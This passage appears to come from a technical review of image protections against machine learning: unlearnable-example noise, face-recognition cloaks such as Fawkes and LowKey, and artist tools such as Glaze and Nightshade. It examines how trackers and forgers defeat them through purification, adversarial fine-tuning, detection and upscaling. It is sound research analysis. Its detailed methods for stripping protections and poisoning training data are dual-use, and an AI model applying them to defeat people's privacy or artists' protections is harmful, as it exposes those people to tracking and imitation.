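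A harder test applied a noise generator, optimised only on CIFAR-10, to two more detailed datasets. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 24.9% accuracy on Flowers102, which has 102 kinds of flower, and 24.2% on 100 ImageNet classes left out of its pretraining. With the older methods, accuracy was 44% to 48% on the flowers and 38% to 59% on the ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy without noise for either dataset, so it is unclear how much of the low accuracy is due to the noise. Five different kinds of older noise gave nearly the same result on the flowers, so the network may not have done much better on clean pictures.

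BAIT also withstood common ways of altering pictures during training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 14% when the trainer cut out parts of pictures or pasted parts of one picture into another, and rose to 21% when the trainer blended pairs of pictures. JPEG compression did little until it became extreme:

| JPEG quality | Clean pictures | BAIT | EMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 82.6 | 15.9 | 68.2 |
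| 50 | 80.0 | 17.1 | 69.9 |
| 20 | 75.6 | 27.5 | 74.2 |
| 10 | 74.0 | 68.1 | 74.5 |

At quality 10, most of the protection disappeared. Li and colleagues point out that such heavy compression visibly damages the pictures, but a trainer mainly cares about accuracy, and 68% is much better than 14%. The pictures are also only 32 pixels wide. Heavy compression might do less harm to the content of a large photograph, where an object covers many more of the small blocks that JPEG compresses separately. Nobody has tested this for BAIT.

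When the trainer also had a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, adding the other nine tenths with BAIT noise raised accuracy only from 67.6% to 71.9%, the smallest increase of any method tested. Putting noise on 30% of the pictures barely harmed the model, which reached 81.7% accuracy, compared with 82.2% when trained on the clean 70% alone. An owner can therefore hope to make their own pictures nearly useless for training, but not to damage a model that has plenty of clean ones.

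### Shallow Semantic Camouflage

Wang and colleagues found that frozen early layers weaken ordinary noise before it reaches the layers the trainer can change, so their method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), searches for noise that gets through the frozen layers. It uses a surrogate network, along with a second, frozen network as a reference for how pretrained early layers respond to natural pictures.

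For each batch of pictures, the surrogate first trains for a few steps on the noisy versions, with the loss

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + λ · ‖G(s(x + δ)) − G(r(x))‖²

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, s stands for the surrogate's early layers, r for those of the reference network, and λ for the weight of the comparison. A layer's channels are its separate feature maps, and the Gram matrix G has one entry for every pair of them. Each entry is the product of the two channels' responses, summed over the whole image. The matrix records which features occur together but not where, so it describes texture more than shape.

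The protector then freezes the surrogate, adjusts the noise to lower the classification loss, and clips it to 8/255. The protector restores the surrogate's earlier weights before the next batch.

In Wang and colleagues' published procedure, the second term acts on the surrogate's weights, although they describe it as a constraint on the noise. It trains the surrogate's early layers to respond to noisy pictures the way the reference responds to clean ones. These layers then act as a filter, and only noise they don't remove can lower the loss.

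The table shows the clean test accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The trainer froze early layers in every row except the first.

| Trainer's starting weights | SSC | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.3 | 11.8 (NTGA) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 22.7 | 32.8 (REM) |
| ImageNet | 33.0 | 46.9 (SHR) |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.3 | 49.8 (SHR) |
| CIFAR-100, strengthened early layers | 47.2 | 56.2 (REM) |

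SSC beat the best of seven older methods by 9 to 14 points in all the pretrained cases. It also transferred to other weights better than the weight-aware noise did. But a network with 33% accuracy has still learned a good deal about the ten classes, and VGG-11 reached 42%. The last row uses the pretraining described in the previous section, which adds extra classifiers to the early layers. The strongest version of this pretraining raised accuracy under SSC to 55%, so a trainer with better early layers can undo much of the protection.

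These figures are harder to interpret because one of them does not match an earlier result. Wang and colleagues state that the trainer froze the first convolution and the first block in this test, where autoregressive noise gave 64%. In their earlier comparison, it gave 34% with the first block frozen and 79% with the first two frozen. The two sets of experiments probably differ in some way that the paper does not describe.

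Neither paper tests the other's method, and BAIT's 14% and SSC's 33% do not show that BAIT is stronger, because the trainer fine-tuned every layer in the BAIT test but froze the early layers in the SSC test. Li and colleagues also tried freezing single blocks and found that BAIT stayed relatively effective, but they did not freeze the first two together, which had weakened older noise the most.

### Tests that are still missing

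The table lists which tests the two papers ran on their own methods.

| Test | BAIT | SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning every layer of a pretrained network | Yes | No |
| Freezing early layers | One block at a time | Yes |
| Freezing all feature layers and training a new final layer | No | No |
| Cutting out, pasting or blending pictures | Yes | No |
| JPEG compression | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | No | No |
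| Removing linear patterns by projection | No | No |
| Purification with a generative model | No | No |
| Detection | No | No |
| A trainer who starts from CLIP or a similarly broad model | No | No |

The missing test with all feature layers frozen matters because this setup is common, takes little compute, and gave the trainer the best result against EMN in the comparison by Lu and colleagues.

The last row matters even more for the future of these methods. Most of the evidence comes from small pictures and from networks pretrained on ImageNet or something smaller. The most advanced network in either paper is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer of moderate size, and Li and colleagues found that transformers resist noise better. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* found a similar difference without pretraining when it counted the weights that still clearly affect the loss during training.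 EMN reduced that count by 81% in a ResNet-18 and by 64% in a ResNet-50, but increased it in a vision transformer. A trainer with a very good pretrained model may also need so few clean pictures, as Kolesnikov and colleagues found, that the protected ones hardly matter.

Adversarial training is worth testing because it worked against most older noise with the same size limit, but the trainer's perturbations must be large enough. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2024) reports that a network trained from scratch on EMN pictures stayed at 10% accuracy when these perturbations were limited to 2/255. Accuracy reached 70% with a limit of 4/255 and 77% with a limit of 6/255.

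Purification is a more direct threat to any protection that people can download as a tool. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a trainer has a few unprotected pictures of the same kind and can run them through the tool. A generative model can then learn to reverse the change by comparing the pictures with and without protection. Once trained, it cleans protected pictures it has never seen. In experiments with older kinds of noise, this returned accuracy almost to its original level. Using a pretrained surrogate to make the noise would not obviously prevent this.

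### One pattern per class

BAIT adds the same pattern to every image in a class, which is a likely weakness. If thousands of cat pictures carry the same noise, averaging them blurs the cats but leaves the noise intact. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that such an average can be enough to make a class's pattern visible. Their projection method defeated class-wise EMN, which, like BAIT, adds just ten patterns to CIFAR-10. The method might also work well against BAIT, although a linear model would first have to find the patterns.

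Zhu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that it could. For N pictures in C classes, they consider random class-wise noise that raises or lowers each of a picture's d numbers by ε. A linear model can then sort the noisy pictures perfectly with a probability of at least

1 − NC · (2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

With ε = 8/255 and the size of CIFAR-10, this number is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For 50,000 pictures in ten classes, it becomes positive only when the pictures are at least about 290 by 290 pixels. In practice the effect appears with much smaller pictures, as a simple linear model correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. The theorem does not directly cover BAIT's patterns, which are optimised rather than random.

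This also makes protected datasets easy to detect. Zhu and colleagues train a linear model or a two-layer network on a dataset and flag the dataset if training accuracy exceeds 70%. The two-layer network reached 57% on clean CIFAR-10 and more than 97% on all six protected versions, including EMN with a separate pattern for each picture. In a second test, they shift the brightness of the training pictures by half the full range, train a larger network on them, and test it on unshifted pictures. Accuracy is poor if the network relies on the pictures' content, but the shift barely affects it if the network relies on the noise.

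The second test flagged all five kinds of noise it was tried on when at least 60% of the pictures carried the noise, but it missed three of the five at 40%. It would therefore probably miss the noise of a photographer who contributes a small share of a dataset. But if most pictures carry noise, a trainer can detect it and use adversarial training only where it is worth the loss in accuracy on clean pictures.

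Shared patterns also require the protector to know how the trainer will sort the pictures into classes. Suppose all dog owners put the same dog pattern on their photographs and a company trains a model to tell breeds apart. The pattern is the same for poodles and terriers, so the model can't use it as a shortcut and has to learn from the dogs themselves. Owners who don't coordinate have the opposite problem, because their patterns for the same class would differ. SSC computes separate noise for each picture, but it also uses the labels.

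### Other tasks

A trainer may want to use pictures for tasks other than classification. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* tested several kinds of noise on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. When one network learned four tasks at once, including scene classification and depth estimation, the noise did little more harm than random noise. Even scene classification hardly suffered, although this kind of noise normally works on classification.

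Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, found the same with a separate network for each task. Three recent methods lowered scene-recognition accuracy from 71% to 68–70%. For segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or surface, the usual score fell from 41.1 to 36.6–41.0.

They train their own noise generator against surrogate models for several tasks. Each training step makes a trial update that helps on one task and checks whether the result also helps on another, which favours noise that is not specific to either. A generator trained on segmentation, object detection and human poses lowered scene recognition to 33% and the segmentation score to 7.5. It also worked against filling in missing parts of pictures, a task not used in its training. So noise does not inevitably fail across tasks, but these experiments do not test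 how the result depends on pretraining.

Li and colleagues tried BAIT noise from CIFAR-10 on a segmentation task and reported scores for five kinds of object. The average score fell from 68 to 50 and the aeroplane score fell from 81 to 40, but the bicycle score rose from 36 to 49. UnSeg, a method designed for segmentation, gave better protection for all five.

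## Face photos cloaked against recognition systems

The protections in the last two sections only take effect when someone trains a network on the protected pictures. Face recognition systems often work without training on them, using a network that has already learned to tell faces apart to compare each new photo with those in a database. A tool that protects face photos therefore has to change how such a network represents them, and keep doing so as new networks appear.

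### Looking up a face

The network, called a feature extractor, turns each photo into a list of numbers, called features, so that photos of the same person have similar features. The gallery is the database of photos labeled with names. The probe is a new photo that the operator wants to identify, for example from a security camera. The simplest systems find the gallery photo whose features are nearest to the probe's and return the name attached to it.

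Suppose an extractor produced only two numbers per photo. A probe of Alice is at (9, 1), and an ordinary photo of her from social media is at (8, 1), a distance of 1. The nearest photo of anyone else is one of Bob at (6, 3), a distance of 3.6, so the system correctly identifies the probe as Alice. A cloak is an alteration Alice could make to her photo before posting it to move it away from the probe. If the cloak moved her photo to (1, 8), the distance would be 10.6, and the system would identify the probe as Bob.

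### How Fawkes and LowKey compute a cloak

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, introduced a tool that moves a user's photos towards the face of someone else. It picks a person whose features are far from the user's, and then solves

minδ ‖Φ(x_T) − Φ(x + δ)‖, subject to DSSIM(x, x + δ) < 0.007

Here Φ is the surrogate extractor, x is the user's photo, x_T is a photo of the other person, and DSSIM measures how different two pictures look to people. The other person doesn't have to be in the gallery, because the cloak only needs to move the photo far enough from the user's real face.

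LowKey has no target face. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, push the photo away from its original position in four extractors at once, by maximising

(1/2n) Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α·LPIPS(x, x′)

where x′ is the cloaked photo and fᵢ is one of the n extractors. A finds the face, crops it and turns it to a standard position, as real systems do. G blurs the picture slightly, so the cloak can't depend on very fine detail. LPIPS is another measure of visible difference, and α sets how much it counts.

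Shan and colleagues reported complete protection against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, but they tested only one person, with 32 probe photos. Cherepanova and colleagues cloaked the gallery photos of 100 people. The table shows the percentage of the time that two of the services still recognised them.

| Service | No cloak | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7 | 77.5 | 0.6 |
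| Amazon, best 50 matches | 95.4 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5 | 74.2 | 0.1 |

Cherepanova and colleagues were testing a competitor's tool, Fawkes, but their test was much larger. Later experiments also found that the first version of Fawkes transferred poorly.

### A game in rounds

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that one-off tests like these miss the main difficulty. They describe cloaking as a game between a user and a tracker, the operator of the unwanted recognition system. Each round goes as follows:

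1. The user cloaks some new photos with the best tool available and posts them.
2. The tracker copies the photos and adds them to those from earlier rounds.
3. The tracker chooses an extractor, and also which of the collected photos to use.

Users and trackers can both adopt new methods, but photos the tracker has already collected keep their original cloaks. Suppose an extractor released in 2023 resists the cloaks of 2021. The tracker can then build a gallery from the photos collected up to 2021 and ignore everything the user posted later, so a better cloak in 2023 would not help. Each cloak therefore has to work against every extractor released while the user still looks like the person in the photo. Shan and colleagues expected cloaks to evolve along with recognition systems, although they acknowledged that Fawkes was not future-proof.

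The argument depends on three premises. The first is that users cannot take back a cloaked photo, which is hard to dispute once the tracker has a copy. Shan and colleagues suggest removing name tags and using right-to-be-forgotten laws, but these laws only help if someone can enforce them against the tracker.

The second premise is that faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did not test this, but cite earlier research in which a model trained on photos of people at 20 could still recognise them at 30. The premise is probably weaker for children.

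The third premise is that recognition models will keep improving in ways that make old cloaks fail. This is the least certain of the three, and most of the experiments concern it.

### Cloaks against other extractors

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They treated 70% of each person's photos as posted online and kept the rest as probes. They then cloaked all of one person's online photos and measured how often the system misidentified that person's uncloaked probes. They repeated this with 20 people and averaged the results.

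With an older extractor called WebFace, the error was 8% for people who didn't use a cloak and 55% to 77% for those who did, depending on the cloaking tool. The next table shows which cloaks substantially raised the error on each extractor.

| Extractor | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Yes (surrogate) | Yes | Yes |
| Celeb1M | No | Yes (surrogate) | Yes |
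| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | No | Yes | Yes |
| MagFace | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | No | No | No |

Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on its own surrogate model but failed on MagFace, a face recognition model from March 2021. LowKey worked on every conventional face extractor tested and failed only on a version of CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces.

These results show that a cloak can fail on an extractor unlike its surrogates, but they are weaker evidence that cloaks become less effective over time. MagFace appeared a month before Fawkes 1.0, and the original CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. Fawkes 0.3 was older than both models, but it also failed on extractors that existed before it.

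Experiments on ordinary photographs better test whether adversarial noise keeps working as networks improve. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made noise, limited to 16/255, against four ImageNet networks from 2015 or earlier and tried it on networks published later. A ResNet-101 from December 2015 classified only 8% of the noisy pictures correctly, compared with 76% of clean ones. A vision transformer from October 2020 classified 57% correctly, compared with 83% of clean ones. The noise was much less effective against the transformer but still lowered its accuracy by 26 percentage points.

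The decline was uneven. One network from May 2018 reached 49%, a higher figure than any of the 2019 networks and one of the April 2020 networks. The May 2018 network was pretrained on an unusually large collection of web photos, so broad pretraining may matter at least as much as the year.

One extractor that resists an old cloak is enough to harm people who have already used it. Fawkes 0.3 had 500,000 downloads before the update. When a person cloaked half their photos with version 0.3 and the other half with version 1.0, the error on Celeb1M was only 6%. In the Alice example, the new cloak moves half her photos far away, but the other half stay near (8, 1), and the system can recognize her from just one of those.

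### What CLIP contributes

CLIP was trained on pictures and captions of all kinds and was not designed for face recognition. Without fine-tuning, it correctly identified 83% of FaceScrub faces. When the person had cloaked their photos with LowKey, its error rate rose only 12 points, from 17% to 29%. This is good evidence that a broad representation can resist a cloak it was not trained to handle.

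Fine-tuning on two large face datasets raised CLIP's accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance. The researchers restored much of it by mixing the new weights with the original ones:

θ = 0.6·θ_tuned + 0.4·θ_CLIP

LowKey still roughly doubled the mixed model's error, from 8% to 16%. The original CLIP was made without any knowledge of the cloak, but the mixed model may not have been, if the researchers chose the value 0.6 by testing on LowKey photos.

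CLIP loses its resistance during fine-tuning even though all three versions are vision transformers with the same design, so the architecture alone cannot be the reason for it. The resistance must depend on the weights that CLIP learned from its broad training data. Those weights may produce better features, or they may be unlike the weights of the face extractors that LowKey targets and become more like them when CLIP trains on faces. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

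A tracker can use CLIP without losing accuracy on ordinary photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran MagFace first and used CLIP, the more resistant model, only when MagFace found no close match. This happened for fewer than 2% of uncloaked photos, and the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

### A tracker that trains on the cloaks

Cloaks can also fail because the tracker adapts to them. Fawkes and LowKey are public tools, so a tracker can run them on any collection of labelled faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked photos of 265 people from FaceScrub, then fine-tuned WebFace on the original and cloaked photos, labelling both versions with the same name. The fine-tuned system identified other people who used these cloaks about as well as people who used none. It also worked on a second collection of celebrity photos.

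This defence depends little on a good pretrained representation. WebFace was vulnerable to all three cloaks until it was trained on examples of them. BridgePure, the cleaning method from the previous section, exploits public tools in a similar way. In both cases, the trainer needs only access to the tool, not progress in computer vision.

The same access makes cloaks easy to detect. A small network trained on photos of 25 people detected cloaking in photos of 20 others with more than 99% accuracy. The tracker could use such a detector to discard cloaked photos and keep any uncloaked ones.

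Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes against a tracker whose feature extractor was unusually robust but had not been trained on Fawkes cloaks. Protection fell to 64%, and a more visible cloak brought it back to 100%. But users would have to know before posting a photo that they need the stronger cloak.

### One unprotected photo

Few people control every photo of themselves, because friends, employers and newspapers also post some. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked photo in the gallery greatly reduced protection. Protection is especially weak against a nearest-neighbour search, because one uncloaked photo of Alice at (8, 1) gives the right answer however many cloaked ones lie at (1, 8). Many people also had photos online before the first cloaking tools came out, and a tracker could build the whole gallery from those.

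*DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a tracker can obtain uncloaked photos automatically. The tracker started with one cloaked photo of a person and an extractor trained with the MagFace method. It recognised about 39% of new, uncloaked photos when the person had used Fawkes and 9% when they had used LowKey. It then added the photos it had recognised to the gallery and kept searching again until it found no more. By then it recognised about 99% with either tool.

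This was a preliminary test on one randomly chosen celebrity, and a system with many false matches would also add strangers to the gallery. But the test shows that LowKey can fail even against an extractor on which it works well at first. The tracker didn't need a better representation or any training on cloaked photos.

### What users could still do

CLIP is also vulnerable to adversarial noise, so someone could make a cloak that targets both CLIP and the older extractors, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge. But such a cloak would protect only photos that the user has not yet posted, and only until a different kind of extractor appears.

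A cloak could also include secret randomness that differs for each user. A tracker who trained on cloaks from the public tool might then learn nothing useful about the cloak on a particular person's photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as an open problem. The randomness would not protect against a tracker who waits for a better extractor.

Users who change their appearance in front of the camera have a timing advantage over those who cloak photos, because the tracker must choose a model first and the user can adapt to it. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes patterns to paint on the face, tested on 20 people in 1,120 photos. However, the user still has to guess which model the tracker uses, and a painted face is much more conspicuous than a cloaked photo.

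### Cloaks from 2025 and 2026

Newer tools often compute one pattern per person, which the user can quickly apply to every photo. But if the cloaked photos resemble one another, a cloaked probe can retrieve cloaked gallery photos of the same person, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Protego*. They added a term to their objective that spreads these photos apart. The recognition system retrieved 72% of a person's photos with no protection, 79% with cloaking but without this term, and 18% with the term.

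Protego also worked on two extractors that were not used to make the cloak. It reduced the share of photos retrieved from 98% to 34% with MagFace and from 82% to 20% with FaceNet, but both extractors are years older than Protego. The paper acknowledges that fine-tuning on protected faces might weaken the cloak, but considers this impractical because someone would have to label the faces by hand. This argument is weak because a tracker can use the published code to cloak a dataset that already has names. It is unknown whether a model trained to resist some people's patterns would also resist other people's.

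*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloaking method that needs only one photo of the user, from which it generates eight synthetic ones to optimise the pattern. On average, 81% to 88% of cloaked probes escaped identification, depending on the dataset and surrogate. But all ten recognition models tested are older than the cloak. The pattern could also change some pixels by up to 32/255, although the nominal limit in the comparison with other methods was 8/255. *AuraMask* (2026) gives another reason to doubt results on familiar models, because some of its photo filters worked very well against ArcFace, the surrogate they were trained against, but poorly against other models.

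Many published results also overstate how well cloaks work because of how researchers prepare the photos. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined thirteen methods and found that most had been tested on whole photos or rough crops. Real systems first rotate and scale the face to a standard position, which can disrupt a cloak's finely tuned pattern. LowKey allowed for this in 2021, but most later methods did not.

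They then measured how often a perturbed photo failed to match the person's own clean photo. The surrogates dated from 2016 to 2019, and the three recognition models were newer. The table gives the protection's average success rate in per cent.

| Perturbation | Whole photo | Aligned face |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial noise | 40.9 | 1.9 |
| Same, optimised with alignment | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Noise concentrated on the face | 75.5 | 35.1 |
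| Same, optimised with alignment | 93.0 | 83.9 |

The last figure is the best recent evidence that a cloak can keep working when the recognition model changes. It also shows that part of the apparent failure on newer models comes from careless preparation and can be fixed. But these newer models are still conventional face extractors, trained on large collections of labelled faces. Neither Parlayıcı and colleagues nor the papers on the two newer cloaks tested an extractor based on a broad model like CLIP, the only kind that defeated LowKey without training on its cloaks or using uncloaked photos.

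## Artwork protected against image generators

Someone who wants to imitate an illustrator usually fine-tunes a pretrained image generator on the illustrator's pictures. Developers of protection tools for artists expected this and optimised their perturbations against pretrained networks from the start. The use of a surrogate with random weights explains much of the failure of unlearnable images, but it can't explain why these tools fail.

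### How a generator learns a style

Most of the tests in this section use versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models that anyone can download. Such a model has two main parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called its latent representation, and can turn that list back into a picture. A denoiser works on the compressed version. In training, the trainer mixes the latent representation with random noise ε, and the denoiser has to predict the noise from the mixture z_t, the noise level t and the caption c. Training minimises the average of

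‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the prediction of a denoiser with weights θ. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, guided by the text.

The original training uses at least hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The model can then learn a new style from very few examples, for the reasons given in the first section.

### What Glaze, Mist and Nightshade change

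Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, introduced a tool that disguises an artist's style. It comes from the same group at the University of Chicago as Fawkes and works in a similar way, with a style in place of a face. As Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe it, Glaze first picks a target style. A style very close to the artist's own would protect little, and a very distant one would require visible noise. A second model repaints the picture x in the target style, which gives x_T. Glaze then looks for the perturbation δ that solves

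minδ ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖

within a limit on visible change, where Φ is a pretrained feature extractor. The Glaze Project gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to a person but has the features of an abstract painting. A generator fine-tuned on such pictures learns to connect the artist's name with the wrong style.

Mist also aims to disrupt imitation, but accounts of its method differ. Martin and colleagues describe an attack on the denoising process. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, describe an attack on the encoder, the half of the autoencoder that compresses pictures, and put Glaze in the same category. The two accounts may refer to different settings of the tool. Anti-DreamBooth, a tool against faked personal photos that also hinders style imitation, clearly targets the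 denoiser. It searches for the perturbation that maximises the denoiser's prediction error, unlike the error-minimising noise described in earlier sections.

Nightshade is designed to damage a concept in models trained on pictures from the web. To poison "dog", the tool generates a picture of something unrelated, such as a cat, and alters a real dog picture so that its features move towards those of the cat. People still see a dog, and the picture keeps its "dog" caption, but a model trained on many such pictures starts to draw cats when asked for dogs. According to *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), fewer than 100 poisoned pictures can corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL. This is enough because even an enormous dataset can contain little material on any one concept. The damage also spreads to related words such as "puppy" and "wolf".

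Poisoning can work against Stable Diffusion XL, a large pretrained model, so extensive pretraining does not by itself make a generator immune. Nightshade and Glaze can both mislead a model that trains directly on the pictures they have altered.

### Restoring the picture before training

A forger can restore a protected picture before training on it, using a model that has learned what natural pictures look like. The model replaces the protected version with a similar picture that is more typical of the model's own training data.

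A simplified calculation for a single pixel shows why this works. Suppose a model predicts the value m for the pixel from its surroundings, with a typical error of s. The forger has the protected value plus some added random noise of typical size σ, and calls the sum y. If both errors follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of the original value is

m + k·(y − m), with k = s² / (s² + σ²)

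Only the fraction k of the perturbation survives. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1. In a flat blue sky, the model might predict a pixel with an error of s = 0.02, so k is about 0.04 and about 96% of the perturbation disappears. The restored pixel is typically wrong by about 0.02, which is hard to see. In a heavily textured painting, s might be 0.1. Half of the perturbation then survives and the typical error rises to about 0.07, so the forger also loses some of the brushwork.

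A better model makes s smaller, which removes more of the perturbation and preserves more of the picture. In this illustration the model predicts m from clean surroundings, but real surroundings are perturbed too. Real restoration also takes many steps and treats all the pixels together.

The idea of cleaning pictures with a diffusion model predates the tools for artists. DiffPure, from 2022, uses one to clean pictures that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier. In 2023 Hadi Dolatabadi, Sarah Erfani and Christopher Leckie applied the same idea to unlearnable datasets in a method called AVATAR, and classifiers trained on the cleaned pictures recovered much of their accuracy. Those classifiers could start from random weights because the diffusion model that cleaned the data supplied the useful prior. A protection that works against every pretrained classifier, as BAIT is meant to, could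 still fail this way.

IMPRESS, also from 2023, was the first method of this kind aimed at style protection. If Glaze has moved a picture's latent representation towards another style, compressing and decompressing the picture with the autoencoder changes it noticeably. IMPRESS therefore searches for a picture that stays close to the protected one but changes little when it passes through the autoencoder.

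*A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who were not already well known from the generator's training data. If that held for restoration in general, pretraining would mainly put famous dead painters at risk, and living illustrators would be fairly safe.

### People judge the imitations

Hönig and colleagues tested this with five historical and five contemporary artists. They assumed that every picture the forger could find was protected, which is the best case for the artist. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures and generated images for ten prompts. They did this for Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, each without a countermeasure and with four different ones, for a total of 15 combinations.

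Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared each result with an image from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected pictures. Five people judged each pair for quality and for style. The success rate is the share of judgements that favour the imitation made from protected art. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked very well.

The most effective countermeasure, called noisy upscaling, restores the pictures with a public model for enlarging images. Its median success rate across the ten artists was above 40% for all three tools, so the annotators still preferred the imitations from unprotected pictures slightly more often, but little of the protection remained. The rate was similar for the historical artists (42.2%) and the contemporary ones (43.5%). This similarity is good evidence that restoration depends on general knowledge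 of pictures and not on knowledge of the particular artist, although each group had only five artists.

Glaze was also weaker than expected when forgers used no countermeasure. About 30% of judgements favoured the imitations made from glazed pictures, whereas the figures in Glaze's original evaluation imply at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute this to small differences between their fine-tuning script, a standard public one, and the Glaze developers' script. A protection that depends on the forger's choice of software is fragile, much like the face cloaks that worked on only some extractors.

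The study also reports a "best of four" result, in which the forger keeps the most convincing of the four restored versions for each prompt. This did better still, but it compares four attempts with one. If all four methods were only as good as training on unprotected art, the best of four attempts would still beat a single attempt about 80% of the time. The result is realistic, since a forger can make several attempts and keep one, but it does not show that restored pictures are better training data than the originals.

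Protection also varied widely between artists. Restoration worked least well for artists the generator imitated badly even from unprotected pictures. Artists cannot find out beforehand whether they are in this group.

The annotators were not artists, and artists might notice differences they missed. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit artists, but most were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. The researchers argue that laypeople's opinions matter anyway, because laypeople buy art. That seems right if the concern is lost commissions, but less so if an artist objects to the imitation itself.

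### The Glaze team's reply

The Glaze Project confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly affected the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the method removes details of the style along with the perturbation, because the upscaling model replaces many of the artist's pixels with its own predictions. Smooth pictures with flat colours are the most vulnerable, and textured ones degrade faster, as the single-pixel calculation above would also suggest.

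The team's first tests, which used its own version of the attack, overstated the loss of quality. The team later added results from Hönig and colleagues' code, which produced better pictures. In its reply, the team still maintains that the attack works best on styles the generator already reproduces well, such as anime. The study's nearly equal rates for historical and contemporary artists are evidence against this, though a contemporary artist can also work in a common style.

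The Glaze Project acknowledges that its tool does little or nothing against imitation of Van Gogh, impressionism or popular kinds of anime, because the base model has already learned them. A forger can therefore imitate these styles without using the protected files.

Glaze 2.1, released in mid-2024, contains changes meant to resist noisy upscaling. It is the latest update that the Glaze Project describes on its website as a response to an attack. If someone has already saved a copy of an image protected with an older version, the update cannot protect that copy. Users of face cloaks have the same problem.

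### Detecting and subtracting the perturbation

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) relies more on public access to the protection tools than on a broad prior. Like BridgePure, it learns from pictures that the trainer has run through a protection tool, but it trains an autoencoder to reconstruct only the perturbation. It then measures how much structure the reconstruction contains, which should be almost none for a clean picture. If it contains enough structure, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the reconstruction.

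LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones, so about one poisoned picture in 5,000 gets through. A poisoner who needs 100 of them in the training set to corrupt a concept would have to publish about 500,000 poisoned pictures of that concept, assuming LightShed works as well on the open web as it did in the tests.

Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed effectively removes Nightshade's perturbations and works on Glaze. The evidence for removal is less clear than for detection. In a later test on Mist, described below, people clearly preferred images made from unprotected pictures to those made from pictures LightShed had cleaned.

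Martin and colleagues examined why detection is so easy and found that the perturbations of Glaze and Nightshade follow the content of each picture and have a regular structure, unlike random noise. Applying both tools to the same picture makes that structure easier to detect, so an artist who uses both for extra safety may make the picture more conspicuous to a company that screens its data. More random perturbations might be harder to detect, but researchers who spoke to Fast Company Middle East warned that such perturbations could make the picture unrecognisable to people.

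### General-purpose models as restorers

Removing a protection once took specialised software. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary image-editing models could do it using only a short written instruction to remove noise. Its eight case studies cover six protection schemes. Only Mist protects against style imitation. UnGANable protects face photos from manipulation, and SIREN adds a signal that shows up in the output of any model fine-tuned on the pictures. The other three, PRC, VINE and Tree-Ring, are watermarks.

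The table shows the percentage of pictures on which each scheme still worked after an attempt to remove the protection. Before any such attempt, every scheme worked on 99% to 100% of pictures. For Mist, the figure is the percentage of generated pictures for which an automatic classifier did not include Van Gogh in its top three guesses.

| Scheme | Comparison method | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
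| UnGANable | 37 (blurring) | 22 (SD3) |
| SIREN | 10 (DiffPure) | 2 (FLUX) |
| PRC | 28 (DiffPure) | 26 (FLUX) |
| VINE | 98 (Regen-VAE) | 88 (FLUX) |
| Tree-Ring | 96 (UnMarker) | 68 (GPT-4o) |
| Mist | 52 (INSIGHT) | 25 (FLUX) |

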